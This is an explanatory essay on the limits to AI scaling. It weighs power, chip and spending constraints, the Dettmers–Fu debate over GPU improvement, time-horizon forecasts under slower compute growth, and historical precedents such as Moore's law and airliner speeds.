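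Power is a related problem. Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. If the largest site's power doubled every year, it would need 16 gigawatts in 2030, about 3% of average American electricity use, and by 2035 more than the whole country uses today. Developers can spread the load over several sites, but new power stations and transmission lines also take years to build.

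Two easier sources of growth may run out sooner:

- Developers have lengthened their training runs by about 1.4-fold a year, which supplied about a third of past growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and that developers will reach this length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029).
- The leading developers have also taken a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If the industry's spending grows 80% a year, such a developer could go from 5% of the total to 50% in about three years. After that, as Epoch AI points out, its growth would depend on how fast the world makes chips.

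The careers charity 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about reasoning models. Letting a model think for a minute before answering was feasible, but the world does not have enough chips to let it think for 10 or 100 minutes about ordinary questions. The gain from longer thinking was therefore partly a one-off.

### Reach the goal by 2030, or slow down

One popular argument is that these limits make the years around 2030 decisive. Both main drivers of AI progress, compute and research staff, have been growing too fast to continue for long. The largest companies can afford the next tenfold increase in spending, but the one after that would cost trillions of dollars, and the supply of talented researchers is also limited. Progress will therefore slow unless AI becomes good enough before about 2032 to pay for its own growth or do much of its own research.

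Training compute would grow more slowly if spending stopped rising and only chips improved. At fourfold growth a year, a 70-fold increase, like the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, takes about three years. With improvements in chips alone, it would take almost eleven.

The argument is weaker on timing. It first circulated in early 2025, and the largest cloud companies have since more than tripled their annual spending from its 2024 level. The financial limit may arrive earlier than expected, but developers will also have more compute when it does. AI that does part of the research can also speed up progress, even if it can't sustain progress alone by the time the limit arrives.

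Other forecasters accept the same limits but expect steady, slower progress. They argue that AI improves linearly while compute grows exponentially. When the funding boom ends, they expect compute to keep growing at the pace of chip improvement and AI to improve perhaps a third as fast as now. AI would then improve steadily, as weather forecasting has.

This forecast is still untested because the slowdown it depends on has not begun. Its main weakness is the claim that progress is linear, which fits scores on many tests but not the time horizon, which has grown exponentially. The forecast of a slower rate does not depend on which measure is used, since both would grow more slowly if compute did.

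### Have chips stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, expects a much earlier end. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argues that AI chips reached their best performance for their cost around 2018, and that later gains came from features designers can add only once, such as faster memory and lower-precision calculations. Further progress is difficult because smaller transistors make calculation cheaper but do much less to speed up the movement of data between memory and the processor, which limits how much of a chip's calculating power can be used.

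Dettmers accepts that AI improves with scale, but he argues that better chips used to offset the exponential increase in compute, so developers paid roughly linear costs for linear gains. Without better chips, he says, costs rise exponentially, and scaling has perhaps one or two years left. He also warns that huge data centres will become a financial liability if better software matters more than scale, and notes that small developers such as China's Moonshot AI have built excellent models with far fewer resources.

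Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on making chips run AI programs efficiently. Fu says leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical calculating power, and chips answering users' questions often use less than 10%. He also argues that the models available at the time showed what older hardware could do, because developers had not yet trained on the newest clusters of more than 100,000 chips. The two men debated in *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a January 2026 episode of The MAD Podcast.

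The unused capacity Fu describes could add only a limited amount of growth. Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would multiply useful compute by five, which equals about 14 months of fourfold growth a year. If growth came only from chips, at 49% a year, the same gain would equal four years. No developer will reach 100%, so the true figures are lower.

The evidence on chip prices goes against Dettmers. Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar grows 49% a year already corrects for the use of shorter number formats, but it uses peak speeds, so it leaves out the memory problem he describes. A better test would measure the cost of training the same model on successive chips.

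His account of past costs is also wrong. Training costs have more than doubled every year since 2016, so better chips never came close to offsetting the growth in compute. An end to chip improvement would therefore slow scaling rather than stop it.

Dettmers's two-year forecast, which runs until December 2027, has done badly in its first year. He wrote that the gains from scaling in 2025 were unimpressive and that those of 2026 and 2027 would need to be larger. In 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster than before, and spending on data centres grew faster than in 2025. This fits Fu's claim that better models would follow the newer hardware, but it doesn't show whether developers also used their chips more fully.

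### Time horizons with less compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown would delay AI's abilities. Becker works at METR, which produces the time-horizon data. Their model has three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
2. Algorithmic efficiency follows the idea production function, with the compute used for experiments as the research input. In steady growth, it grows at λ/β times the rate of that compute.
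3. Training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's research compute, so both grow at the same rate.

Together these give a simple result:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

The time horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so c is constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes models of different sizes trained in nearly the same way. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they corrected for how developers had divided compute between model size and data. They do not consider the test decisive because the line flattened slightly for the largest models and the data covered only two families.

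They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than the old trend suggests. The second delay is longer because AI has further to go to reach 80%, so more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows.

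The equation can also describe a world in which AI keeps a constant share of output. If performance per dollar grew 49% a year and budgets grew with the world economy, compute would double about every 19 months. Since OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025, the time horizon would also double at about that pace, compared with every seven months in the data.

The forecast delays depend most on two assumptions. The model treats compute as the only limit on research, so it rules out AI speeding up progress by doing research itself. If AI did this, the forecast delays would be too long. The model also assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes the same proportional increase in compute. Nguyen and Fithian found that some stretches of the scale were much easier for AI than others, so the past trend may be a poor guide to tasks lasting a month.

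AI's time horizon has recently doubled as fast as every four months. At that pace, AI would reach a given milestone sooner and make more of the progress towards it before compute growth slows, so the slowdown would delay the milestone less.

### Which precedents people remember

Moore's law is famous partly because it lasted. A fair estimate of how long such trends continue would require choosing technologies before knowing how they turned out. Nagy and colleagues' comparison of 62 technologies is broader than most, but includes only those with at least ten years of data.

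People predicted the end of Moore's law many times. In the late 1970s and 1980s many engineers doubted that light could print features smaller than about a thousandth of a millimetre, but chip makers had done so by the 1990s. In 1999 Paul Packan of Intel warned in the journal *Science* that nobody knew how to solve several problems that would soon limit how small transistors could get. Intel's Pentium III processor of that year had up to 28 million transistors. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 had 80 billion, a doubling every two years, although the H100 was more than seven times as large.

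Packan was right about the obstacles. Leaking current, one of the problems he described, helped end the rapid rise in clock speeds around 2005, but designers found other uses for extra transistors. The same may happen with the memory problem that Dettmers describes. However, past false alarms do not prove that his warning is wrong, and Moore's law did eventually slow.

Airliner speed is an example of growth that lasted for decades and then stopped. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 330 kilometres an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 950, an increase of nearly 5% a year for 22 years. Airliners now cruise at about 900 kilometres an hour. If the earlier growth had continued, they would fly at about 25,000, close to the speed of a satellite in orbit.

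Engineers knew how to build faster airliners. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Boeing gave the 747 a raised cockpit so that it could later become a freighter, because in the 1960s the company expected supersonic aircraft to take over long-distance travel. But air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, and too few passengers would pay for the extra fuel.

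Research on airliners continued after their speed levelled off, and new ones now burn roughly half as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as those of the late 1960s. AI could follow a similar course, with its most ambitious models levelling off while cheaper ones keep improving.

Airliners stopped getting faster when an extra kilometre an hour cost more than passengers would pay for it. AI companies also need customers to pay enough to cover the cost of further progress. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon's capital spending rose 118% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Amazon believes its cloud revenue can grow more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028, so spending that kept doubling would soon exceed the revenue meant to pay for it.
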